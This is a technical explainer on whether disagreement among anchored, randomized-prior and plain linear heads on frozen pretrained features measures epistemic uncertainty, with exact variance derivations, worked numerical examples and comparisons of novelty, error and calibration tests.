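# Anchored and randomized-prior ensembles on shared frozen features: does their disagreement mean anything?

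## What it means for heads on a frozen backbone to disagree

A head ensemble is a set of small prediction models that share a backbone, a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. For each input x, the backbone produces a feature vector φ(x), which every head uses to make its own prediction. Practitioners train several heads so they can use the disagreement between predictions to judge how well the training data support them. More disagreement suggests weaker support. But the heads also start from random weights, and two popular variants, anchored ensembles and randomized prior functions, deliberately add more randomness. The disagreement may therefore reflect the data or only these random draws.

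Suppose a clinic has 900 labelled photos of benign and malignant skin lesions, too few to train a large image network from scratch. It instead runs each photo through ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday images, and stores the 2,048 features it outputs. The clinic then trains ten linear heads on these features. Each head multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of malignancy. For a new photo of an ordinary mole, much like dozens in the training set, the ten heads give probabilities between 0.04 and 0.07. For an accidental photo of a carpet, their probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. Users hope the heads will agree on familiar photos and disagree on unfamiliar ones like this, but nothing in the setup guarantees it.

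In a similar real case, Jain and Bates (2025, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*) trained ten two-layer heads on ResNet-50 features of 900 skin-lesion photos. When the heads are linear, as in the clinic, Gillis and Spadon (2026, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*) call the result a last-layer ensemble.

The older alternative is a whole-network ensemble, also called a deep ensemble, which consists of several complete networks trained separately. It needs far more parameters and computation than several heads on one backbone. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a satellite-image classifier whose backbone has about 12.5 million parameters and whose heads have about 0.1 million each. Five heads add roughly 4% to the size of the model, whereas four more networks would add 400%. At prediction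 time, the backbone runs once per image, however many heads there are. Training the heads also takes little computation, because the features never change and can be computed once and stored.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Users want disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains for a given input even with unlimited data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that keeps landing on each side equally often. After many tosses, an observer is nearly certain that the coin is fair, so almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next toss is as unpredictable as before.

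*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B. Labels for type A are fair coin flips, while labels for type B all equal one hidden bit, set in advance by a coin toss. Every training example is of type A, and the task is to predict a label for type B. The uncertainty is epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. However many type-A examples are added, the prediction stays at fifty-fifty, but a single type-B example settles it. Similarly, another thousand moles would teach the clinic very little about carpet. A fair test of disagreement therefore has to take into account where the new data come from.

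### Two ways to measure disagreement

The simplest measure is variance. For each class, take each head's probability, subtract the average over the heads and square the result; then average over heads and classes. The alternative is the mutual information score, also known as BALD, which for K heads with predictions p₁ to p_K is

I(x) = H[(1/K) Σ p_k] − (1/K) Σ H[p_k].

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the classes, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is. The score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

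Suppose two heads give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Each head alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the score is about 0.53. The variance is 0.16. If both heads instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each head alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score and the variance are both 0. A user who saw only the averaged prediction couldn't tell whether the heads were confident and contradicted each other or both gave the two outcomes equal probability.

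Variance and mutual information don't always rank inputs the same way. Heads that give 0.55 and 0.45 for some class have the same variance as heads that give 0.99 and 0.89, but the mutual information is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 for the second. Jain and Bates show that with two classes and plenty of data, mutual information is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, so the same variance gives higher mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain.

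### Where the differences come from

Heads on the same features can differ in six ways, and experiments often combine several of them:

- Starting weights, the random values at which training begins. Heads that differ only in these are plain heads.
- Data order, the sequence in which training examples arrive.
- Data subset, where each head trains on its own sample of the examples.
- Target noise, random changes to the training labels, drawn separately for each head.
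- An anchor, a random set of weights that each head pays a penalty for leaving.
- A prior function, a fixed random function added to each head's output.

Jain and Bates measured how much two of these sources contribute. They randomly reweighted the training set many times, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the mutual information into a part due to the random seed (starting weights and data order) and a part due to the reweighted data. On the skin-lesion features, the data part was about 0.55 times the seed part. In the other three tasks, which involved training or fine-tuning whole networks, it was between 0.21 and 0.50 times the seed part. They think this explains why seed-only ensembles work, because the seeds supply the larger part of an estimate that becomes correct as data accumulate. A sceptic could instead see it as a problem that most of the spread came from the seeds.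 The proof of correctness also assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its parameters, which Jain and Bates concede looks tenuous for deep networks.

Some of the spread in the heads' predictions can have almost nothing to do with their training data. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), which concerns models that predict energies and forces, includes a baseline that adds random noise of equal size to all the weights of one trained head, without further training. The variance of the resulting predictions is proportional to the squared length of the feature vector. It therefore differs between inputs and may look sensible, but it would be the same if every training label had been different.

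Plain heads may have the opposite problem of differing too little. Anumasa and colleagues point out that heads trained on the same features and labels with the same objective can converge to nearly the same function. This is called diversity collapse, and it leaves almost no disagreement even on carpet.

Anchors and prior functions are attempts to keep heads from all agreeing on inputs unlike their training data. Their inventors objected that ordinary ensembles have no prior, meaning a starting range of beliefs that holds until data change it. Osband and colleagues raise this objection about bootstrap ensembles, whose members train on resampled data. If a learning agent has only observed rewards of zero, every resampled dataset contains only zeros, and every member may predict zero everywhere, including places the agent has never visited. The clinic would have the same problem if all 900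 lesions were benign, because every head could learn to answer "benign" to any image, even one of carpet, and the heads would then agree perfectly.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed anchoring as the remedy. Before training, each member gets its own anchor, a full set of weights drawn from a chosen prior distribution. The training loss then includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the member's weights and its anchor. Standard regularisation instead pulls every member towards the same point, usually zero. The fit to the data outweighs the penalty where the training data constrain the weights. Elsewhere the weights stay near the anchor, and because the anchors differ between members, the predictions do too.

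A randomized prior function works on the output instead. Each member receives its own random function, which never trains, and a trainable part adjusts until the sum of the two fits the labels. On the training data the trainable part has to cancel the random function. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, and whatever it fails to cancel shows up as disagreement. Osband and colleagues suggest an advantage for deep networks, where the initial weights otherwise do two jobs at once, as the prior and as the starting point for optimisation. (For linear models with squared error, anchors and prior functions come to the same thing.)

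In both methods, the size of the disagreement far from the data matches, by design, the size someone chose for the random draws. The disagreement can therefore be informative only through where it remains after training, which depends on the features. The clinic's 900 photos can span at most 900 of the 2,048 directions in feature space. The training features do not vary along the rest, the unseen directions, so the labels do not constrain a head's weights there. If the carpet's features point partly along those directions, anchored heads can disagree about it. But if the backbone maps the carpet onto the same features as a mole, each head makes the same prediction for both. Gillis and Spadon call this feature collapse and distinguish it from diversity collapse, because no change to the heads can undo it.

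### Three tests of whether disagreement means anything

Papers that call disagreement "meaningful" have at least three different achievements in mind, and it helps to give each a name.

The data test is whether disagreement falls where data are added. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, state a strict version: for any input, a larger training set that contains the smaller one should never produce more epistemic uncertainty. They prove that exact mutual information obeys this on average when the new examples are independent draws from the same source. The approximations used in practice mostly obey it, with some blatant exceptions. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports one such exception, for an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Its uncertainty rose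 as training images were added, up to about a thousand, and fell beyond that. These were whole networks, so ensembles of heads are not the only ones that can fail the test. With a fixed noise level, the noise-on-weights baseline also fails, because its spread doesn't depend on how many examples the head was trained on.

The novelty test measures whether disagreement ranks out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those from a different source than the training data, above familiar ones. Gillis and Spadon train a network on five CIFAR-10 classes. They use the other five as near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, and photos of house numbers as far-OOD inputs, which don't. Which inputs count as familiar is partly a convention. *DisCoPatch* (2025) treats corrupted versions of familiar images as OOD inputs to detect, while the full-spectrum setting in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) treats them as familiar,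 so detectors should not flag them.

The usual score for such rankings is AUROC. As *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains, it is the probability that a random positive example, here an OOD input, scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three familiar photos have disagreement 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and three unfamiliar ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, then eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it does not measure the overall size of disagreement, which is the part that the random draws control most directly.

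Calibration error is a different matter, although the same papers often report it. It compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the standard form, expected calibration error: sort n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

If 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other 40 have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.55, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This average can hide a badly calibrated bin, which is why *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum over bins for risk-averse uses. Both measures describe the ensemble's averaged prediction, so ten identical heads could have zero calibration error with no disagreement.

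The error test measures whether disagreement ranks wrong predictions above right ones. This is usually what a user cares about, but *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that researchers often promise to detect errors and then run the novelty test instead. The two tests can give very different results. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a network that classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, and 80.4% after the photos are brightened by a factor of two. A detector that flagged every brightened photo and no original would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on the novelty test. But given a thousand of each, it would flag 804 photos that the network classified correctly and miss the 63 errors among the originals, so its AUROC on the error test would be about 0.65.

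Photos from entirely new classes make things easier, since any prediction for them must be wrong. Even there, Guérin and colleagues found that a perfect OOD detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar inputs. The choice of training method can also push the two tests in opposite directions. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one network normally and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at spotting foreign images and worse at ranking its own errors on familiar ones. (Their scores came from single networks rather than from disagreement.)

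The error test is also a slightly unfair measure of disagreement, because heads should not disagree about aleatoric errors. Two heads that both give (0.5, 0.5) will be wrong half the time, and their mutual information is correctly zero. A low AUROC on errors can therefore mean either that the disagreement is noise or that most of the errors are aleatoric.

Disagreement can also miss errors that don't come from randomness. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors, much larger than the heads discussed here, on frozen image features to forecast how a simulated block moves when a robot pushes it. In familiar conditions, disagreement identified the worst quarter of one-step errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Then they made the floor slippery. The simulator applies this change without any randomness, and a model trained on varied friction could in principle learn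 it. Forecast error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

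## Exact theory for linear heads trained with squared error

For linear heads trained with squared error, algebra gives the exact disagreement on any input and shows which part comes from the data and which from the random draws. A linear head's prediction is φ(x)ᵀw, where w is its weight vector. Training minimises the squared differences between these predictions and the labels. Squared error is the usual choice for numerical targets, such as lesion thickness, but it also works for classes if the labels are coded as 0 and 1. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) trains image classifiers this way.

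### The variance that heads ought to have

Bayesian regression supplies a right answer to compare the heads with. It makes two assumptions. Before any data arrive, each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ, the prior. And each label equals the true linear function of the features plus normal noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the range of beliefs about the weights that remains after seeing the data. Its covariance matrix is

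Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹,

where Φ has one row of features per training example and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for x has variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), a formula that Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives for regression on a network's features. It leaves out the noise in the new label itself, so it measures only epistemic uncertainty.

The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. Take a direction in feature space (strictly, an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ) and let e be the sum of the squared components of the training features along it. The data shrink the variance of the weight in that direction from λ to λr, where

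r = σ²/(σ² + λe).

More examples make e larger and r smaller. In a direction the training data doesn't cover, e is 0, so r is 1 and the prior variance is unchanged.

Suppose there are only two features, nine training photos all have φ = (1, 0), and σ² = λ = 1. Then ΦᵀΦ = diag(9, 0), the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 0, and Σ = diag(0.1, 1). A new input with the same features as the training photos, (1, 0), has a Bayesian variance of 0.1. The input (3, 0), which points the same way but is three times as long, has a variance of 0.9, and (0, 1), which lies in an unseen direction, has a variance of 1.

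### Five ways to train the heads

The most familiar procedure is ridge regression, which adds the penalty (σ²/λ)‖w‖² to the squared error and so pulls every head towards zero. This loss has exactly one minimum, at w = ΣΦᵀy/σ², where y is the list of labels. Every head trained to convergence ends up there, whatever its starting weights, so the variance is 0 on all inputs, including (0, 1). Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, note that ensemble members may overfit without regularisation but may lose their diversity with it. Large networks lose only part of their diversity, unlike linear heads.

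Without the penalty, each step of gradient descent changes w by a multiple of Φᵀ(y − Φw), which is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The steps therefore cannot change the part of w in the unseen directions. After convergence, each head's weights are the same least-squares fit plus the part of its own random start in those directions. If the starting weights have variance λ and P is the matrix that keeps only the unseen part of a vector, the variance of the heads' predictions at x is λ‖Pφ(x)‖². In the example, this is 0 at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and 1 at (0, 1).

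These numbers would be correct if the labels contained no noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) credits Matthews and colleagues with proving that, in noiseless linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent from a prior draw produces an exact draw from the posterior. With noisy labels, the heads are overconfident. Nine labels with noise variance 1 leave a posterior variance of about 0.1 in the first weight, but the heads agree perfectly on that weight because they all fit the same nine labels, noise included.

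The argument also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps need not be weighted sums of the training features. It can therefore change the weights in unseen directions, and the exact formula no longer applies.

Anchoring puts the penalty back but gives each head its own target. A head with anchor w₀ minimises

‖y − Φw‖² + (σ²/λ)‖w − w₀‖²,

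and the solution is w = Σ(Φᵀy/σ² + w₀/λ). Only w₀ differs between heads. Since its covariance is Σ_prior = λI, the covariance of the trained weights is ΣΣ_prior⁻¹Σ, which here is Σ²/λ. Pearce and colleagues derive this expression for any model with a normal prior and a likelihood that is normal in the parameters, a condition that linear regression meets exactly. In the example it equals diag(0.01, 1). The variance is right at (0, 1) but ten times too small at (1, 0) and (3, 0), where it is 0.01 and 0.09.

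The missing piece is target noise. Osband and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3 that a head becomes an exact draw from the posterior if it also trains on its own noisy copy of the labels, y + ε, where each entry of ε has variance σ². The solution is now w = Σ(Φᵀ(y + ε)/σ² + w₀/λ), and its covariance is

Σ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/λ)Σ = ΣΣ⁻¹Σ = Σ.

The first term in the brackets comes from the target noise and the second from the anchors. Each head must draw its noise once and keep it, because noise redrawn at every pass over the data would average out and leave only the anchors' contribution.

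A randomized prior function that is linear in the same features is equivalent to anchoring. The head's output is φ(x)ᵀ(w₀ + u), where w₀ is fixed and training adjusts u under a penalty on ‖u‖². Substituting w = w₀ + u turns this into a penalty on ‖w − w₀‖², which gives the anchored loss. Osband and colleagues use the same substitution to complete their proof. As with anchoring, the covariance is Σ with target noise and ΣΣ_prior⁻¹Σ without it.

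| Training procedure | Covariance of the weights | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (3, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ridge penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from random weights, no penalty | λP | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchors, no target noise | ΣΣ_prior⁻¹Σ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Anchors with target noise | Σ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Linear prior function with target noise | Σ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

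The last row depends on the penalty. The general algorithm that Osband and colleagues propose for deep networks has no explicit penalty on the trainable part. If a linear head is trained without one by plain gradient descent, both the prior function and the trainable part's random start remain in the unseen directions. Their variances add, so the heads disagree more there than the designer of the prior function may have intended.

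The idea behind Lemma 3 predates its use in deep learning. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) traces an equivalent formula to geostatistics, where a 1978 book calls it Matheron's rule. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses the name "sample-then-optimise" and credits Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

### How anchors fall short, and a repair

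The 2018 workshop paper on anchoring announced in its abstract that the method "allows the ensemble to perform Bayesian inference". The 2020 paper is more careful. Its Lemma 1.1 rewrites the anchored covariance as

ΣΣ_prior⁻¹Σ = Σ − ΣΣ_like⁻¹Σ,

where Σ_like⁻¹ = ΦᵀΦ/σ² measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The subtracted term can't be negative, so anchoring without target noise generally gives too little variance. At (1, 0) it subtracts 0.09 from the correct 0.1.

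Theorem 3 in the same paper shows that the ensemble gives the correct variance for "extrapolation parameters", which have no effect on the training predictions but may affect new ones. For example, if an image classifier trains on handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always 0, the weights on those pixels are extrapolation parameters. Their variance after training equals the prior variance.

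In frozen features, an unseen direction is more often a combination of features than a single feature that is always 0, like the pixel. Suppose the nine training photos had φ = (1, 1) instead. The labels would then constrain the sum of the two weights and leave their difference free. Neither weight is an extrapolation parameter, but the prior has the same variance in every direction, so one can rotate the axes and apply the theorem to the difference. Anchored heads have the correct variance of 2 at (1, −1), with or without target noise. At (1, 1), their variance is 0.105 with target noise and only 0.0055 without it. An input whose features each have an ordinary size can therefore cause strong disagreement if two features that always rose together in the training photos no longer do.

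Pearce and colleagues also show how to get the exact posterior without touching the labels. According to their Theorem 1, the anchors need the larger covariance

Σ_anc = Σ_prior + Σ_prior Σ_like⁻¹ Σ_prior,

while the penalty stays the same. In the original example this is diag(10, 1). The anchors must vary more in the direction that the data constrain, to make up for the shrinkage that follows. The authors consider this infeasible for most models, since it requires Σ_like in advance, so in practice they draw anchors from the prior and accept the smaller variance.

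The obstacle is minor for linear heads, because one pass over the stored features is enough to compute an anchor with exactly the covariance in Theorem 1. That anchor is w₀ + λΦᵀε/σ², where w₀ is a draw from the prior and ε contains one noise value per training example. In the example, the anchor's first coordinate is the sum of one prior draw and nine noise values, with a total variance of 10. Substituting this anchor into the anchored solution gives the same weights as adding ε to the labels. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* recommends moving the noise into the penalty this way because training computes the penalty's gradient exactly at every step but estimates the data term's gradient from small random batches.

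### The values are random, but their location is not

The exact covariance splits into a part from the anchors and a part from the target noise. At (1, 0), the anchors contribute 0.01 and the target noise 0.09. At (0, 1), the anchors contribute all of the variance. The anchors' share in each direction is r, so it shrinks as the data in that direction increase. An ensemble therefore needs the target noise to give correct error bars on familiar inputs, but can mostly do without it if the only goal is to detect unfamiliar ones.

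At (0, 1), each head's prediction is the second number in its anchor, and the nine labels have had no effect on it. The disagreement there therefore only repeats the random numbers the heads started with. But those numbers varied equally in both directions, and training reduced the variation in only one, so the remaining disagreement shows where the data had no effect. With nine examples at (0, 1) as well, the variance there would also have fallen to 0.1.

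Randomness carries no such information unless training reshapes it in this way. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* examined heads whose random starting weights spread their variance almost evenly over all directions. Fine-tuning the heads on a likelihood loss mainly increased the variance, without aligning it with the directions that mattered for the data.

In an unseen direction, the disagreement is proportional to the prior variance that the designer chose. Raising λ from 1 to 4 raises the variance at (0, 1) from 1 to 4. At (1, 0), with target noise, the same change raises it only from 0.1 to 0.108, because nine examples outweigh either prior. The disagreement also depends on the features' units. Multiplying the second feature by ten, with the same prior on its weight, multiplies the disagreement along that feature by a hundred.

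This choice can also change which inputs look most unfamiliar. The input (4, 0) points the same way as every training photo, but with λ = 1 its variance is 1.6, compared with 1 at (0, 1). With λ = 4 the order reverses, and the variance is 1.73 at (4, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). The scale of the prior can therefore change AUROC, even though multiplying all scores by the same constant does not. He et al. saw a similar effect in whole networks, where the scale of the labels relative to the random functions could determine the trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data.

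The variance at (4, 0) is rightly high, because an uncertain slope makes predictions more uncertain the further out it is applied. This is useful for anticipating errors but can be a problem for the novelty test. One remedy is to divide the variance by its value before training, λ‖φ(x)‖². The resulting ratio is the fraction of the original variance that remains, which is 0.1 at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), and 1 at (0, 1).

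Because of the same property, a linear head's posterior draws need not return to the prior far from the training data. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* writes each posterior draw as the posterior mean, plus a draw from the prior, minus a correction that cancels the prior draw near the training data. In its example models, similarity between inputs fades with distance, so the correction fades too and the draws return to the prior. A linear head measures similarity by the product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), which doesn't fade with distance. At (300, 0) the correction still removes 90% of the prior variance. Only inputs whose features are at right angles to all the training features, like (0, 1), keep all of it.

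### The labels make no difference

If σ² and λ are fixed in advance, none of the five variances depends on the labels y. The labels shift all heads by the same amount, so they affect the heads' average but not their spread. If the clinic shuffled its thickness measurements at random among the photos and retrained its heads with the same random draws, the predictions would become useless, but the disagreement on each input would stay the same.

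The noise-on-weights baseline and exact Bayesian regression both compute variance without using the labels, but only the Bayesian variance depends on the training inputs, through ΦᵀΦ.

It also limits what we can learn about errors from the disagreement among such heads. If the nine labels at (1, 0) were all 0, or if five were 100 and four were −100, the variance would be 0.1 in both cases. The second set of labels makes σ² = 1 clearly wrong, but we could not tell this from the disagreement. We also could not tell that the true relationship is curved where the model assumes a straight line. Estimating the noise from the labels makes the variance depend on them again. He et al., for example, give their networks an extra output that learns a separate noise level for each input. Osband et al. use bootstrap resampling for a similar reason, since the spread it produces depends on how much the labels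 vary.

If labels don't matter, it should be possible to measure the disagreement without them. Random network distillation, a method from reinforcement learning, comes close to doing this. It trains one network to imitate another that is random and fixed, and treats a large error on a new input as a sign of novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of such networks. In the linear case, a head starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent to match another random head on the training features. After training, the two can differ only in unseen directions. Both contribute variance λ there, so half the expected squared error is λ‖Pφ(x)‖², the same as for unpenalised heads trained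 on real labels.

### More data can increase the disagreement

Exact Bayesian regression passes the strict data test, because each new example adds a term to Σ⁻¹, which can only shrink Σ. The labels don't affect Σ, so one can compute the reduction before labeling the new example. A tenth photo at (1, 0) would lower the variance there from 0.1 to 0.091, while a first photo at (0, 1) would lower the variance at that point from 1 to 0.5.

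Unpenalised gradient descent also passes, because new examples can only remove unseen directions. Anchoring without target noise can fail. For example, if the tenth photo has φ = (1, 1), the variance at (1, 0) falls from 0.1 to 0.095 with target noise, but rises from 0.01 to 0.0113 without it, even though the heads have been trained on one more photo.

This happens because the new photo's label constrains the sum of the two weights. If a head's anchor gives it a large second weight, training slightly lowers its first weight to compensate. Randomness that used to affect only (0, 1) now also affects (1, 0). Disagreement rises slightly at (1, 0) and falls from 1 to 0.28 at (0, 1). An anchored ensemble that narrowly fails the strict data test may therefore still minimize its loss exactly.

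### A few heads give a rough estimate

All these variances describe an infinite number of heads. With K heads, the observed variance is only an estimate. Zanger and colleagues show that for very wide networks it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For linear heads with normal random draws this holds at any size, since the heads' predictions are independent normal variables once the features and labels are given. The relative standard error is therefore

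√(2/(K − 1)).

That is about 71% for 5 heads, 47% for 10, and 25% for the 32 heads that Gillis and Spadon use in their last-layer ensembles. Reducing it to 10% takes 201 heads. With five heads, the estimate is below the true variance about 59% of the time and below a quarter of it about 9% of the time.

Pearce and colleagues used 5 to 10 networks per ensemble and argued that a small number is enough because the output has few dimensions, however many the input has. The formula supports them in that it depends only on K. But an error of 47% to 71% is large if the variance is meant to serve as an error bar.

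Ranking inputs is easier when their true variances are far apart. With target noise, five heads mistakenly rank (1, 0) above (0, 1) about 2% of the time. For (3, 0) and (0, 1), whose variances are 0.9 and 1, they get the order wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. Omitting the target noise makes the variance at (1, 0) too small, but the variance at (0, 1) is then 100 times larger, and the error rate for that pair falls to about 0.03%. Heads that give the wrong error bars can therefore be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

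The variance across linear heads has an exact formula, so it doesn't have to be estimated from an ensemble. With 2,048 features, Σ has about 4.2 million entries, and an ordinary computer can calculate it in seconds. This matrix gives the variance that infinitely many heads would give, and with squared error and a shared noise level, the same matrix works for every output class. Training separate heads makes more sense when there are too many features to compute Σ, or when the heads are classifiers or nonlinear and no exact formula exists.

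### When the unseen directions run out

The clinic has 900 photos and 2,048 features, so at least 1,148 directions are unseen. The heads can therefore disagree about the carpet. But they will also disagree about a new photo of an ordinary mole, because its feature vector will usually have some component outside the span of the training photos' feature vectors. Whether the carpet stands out depends on how much more of its feature vector lies outside that span, and the choice of anchors cannot change that. None of the five procedures can undo feature collapse either, because their formulas depend on the new input only through φ(x).

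With 100,000 photos, there may be no unseen directions. Unpenalised heads would then agree on every possible input, including carpets, once they had fully converged. Disagreement between anchored heads shrinks more gradually, because it depends on how much data there is in each direction. Suppose the training features have an average squared component of only one millionth along some direction. Over 100,000 photos, the squared components add up to e = 0.1. With σ² = λ = 1, the Bayesian variance of that weight is 0.91, nearly the whole prior variance. Anchored heads with target noise reproduce this variance.

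Unpenalised heads behave much worse in this direction. They all converge to the same least-squares weight, so the variance across heads is zero. But that weight is mostly label noise, and its variance over repeated datasets would be σ²/e = 10. For large training sets, this is a stronger reason to use anchors and target noise than anything that happens in directions with no data.

Even the exact posterior can be too confident when there are few features and many examples. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* illustrates this with a model with 500 random features, fitted to 5,000 closely spaced data points. The points are largely redundant, but fitting them uses up the model's degrees of freedom, so its predictions away from the data are arbitrary and have too little uncertainty. The thesis calls this variance starvation. A model with effectively infinitely many features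 does not have this problem on the same data.

Lorsung reports a related failure in networks that learn their features in the usual way and then apply exact Bayesian regression to them. These models can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, including in gaps between clusters of training points. The regression is correct for the given features, but the features were trained only to fit the data, so they may not vary in ways that would allow different predictions inside the gap. Lorsung's remedy is to train the features with several auxiliary predictors that share them and have to fit the data while extrapolating differently. These predictors are discarded after training. A clinic with a frozen backbone can't retrain its features, so the directions its backbone kept limit how informative its heads can be.

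## Theory for classifiers, early stopping and nonlinear heads

The heads predict probabilities, so the clinic would probably train them with cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy has no closed-form solution, so the exact covariances for linear regression no longer hold. Unseen directions matter as much as before, but the disagreement also depends on the labels and on how long the heads train.

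A linear classifier head converts its weighted sum φ(x)ᵀw, the logit, into p = 1/(1 + exp(−φ(x)ᵀw)), here the probability that a lesion is benign. With y = 1 for benign photos and y = −1 for malignant ones, the cross-entropy loss is

Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢφᵢᵀw)).

### With a shared penalty, all linear heads end up the same

The curvature of this loss along a direction v is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(φᵢᵀv)², which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, so it has no separate valleys in which different heads could get stuck. A penalty of ‖w‖²/(2λ) adds curvature 1/λ in every direction, which makes the minimum unique. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the penalised minimum exists and is unique even when the loss alone has no finite minimum.

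So, as with ridge regression, ten heads trained to convergence with the same photos, labels and penalty would be identical, even with more than two classes. Diversity collapse is mathematically certain for linear heads with a shared penalty, whereas Anumasa and colleagues describe it as something that cross-entropy can cause.

### Without a penalty, the starting weights fade slowly

Data are linearly separable if some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. The clinic's photos almost certainly are, because 900 linearly independent feature vectors are separable whatever their labels. No finite weights then minimize the loss, because once a head classifies every photo correctly, doubling its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit as training continues.

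Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where they go. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest w for which yᵢφᵢᵀw ≥ 1 on every training example. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually dominates and every head points in the same direction. The theorem applies directly to a last layer on fixed, separable features, and a similar theorem covers more than two classes.

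But this takes a very long time. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error takes roughly the square of the number of steps. In the two-feature example, with all nine photos at (1, 0) labelled benign and a learning rate of 0.01, two heads that start with first weights of 1 and −1 have almost equal first weights after 1,100 steps, 4.59 and 4.54. Their second weights haven't changed, because every photo's second feature is 0. A head whose second weight is 1 still points 12 degrees away from ŵ, which is (1, 0), after 1,100 steps, and 6 degrees away after 110,000.

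The effect of this depends on the input. At (0, 1), two heads with second weights of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, however long they train. At (1, 1), which is partly familiar, they give about 0.996 and 0.973 after 1,100 steps. After 110,000 steps, both give more than 0.999, because the shared part of their logits has grown while the difference between them is still 2. The same would happen for a carpet whose features have some component along ŵ.

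Gradient descent on cross-entropy, as on squared error, moves the weights only by combinations of the training features, so it never changes them in the unseen directions. Soudry and colleagues prove that ρ(t) converges if the support vectors, the examples with the smallest margin, span all the training features. Its limit depends on the starting weights only through their part in the unseen directions. In that case the variance of the logits converges to λ‖Pφ(x)‖², as for unpenalised regression heads, but a classifier's confidence keeps growing, which makes this variance hard to see from the probabilities alone.

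Soudry and colleagues also saw this growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 as the network became more confident about its remaining mistakes.

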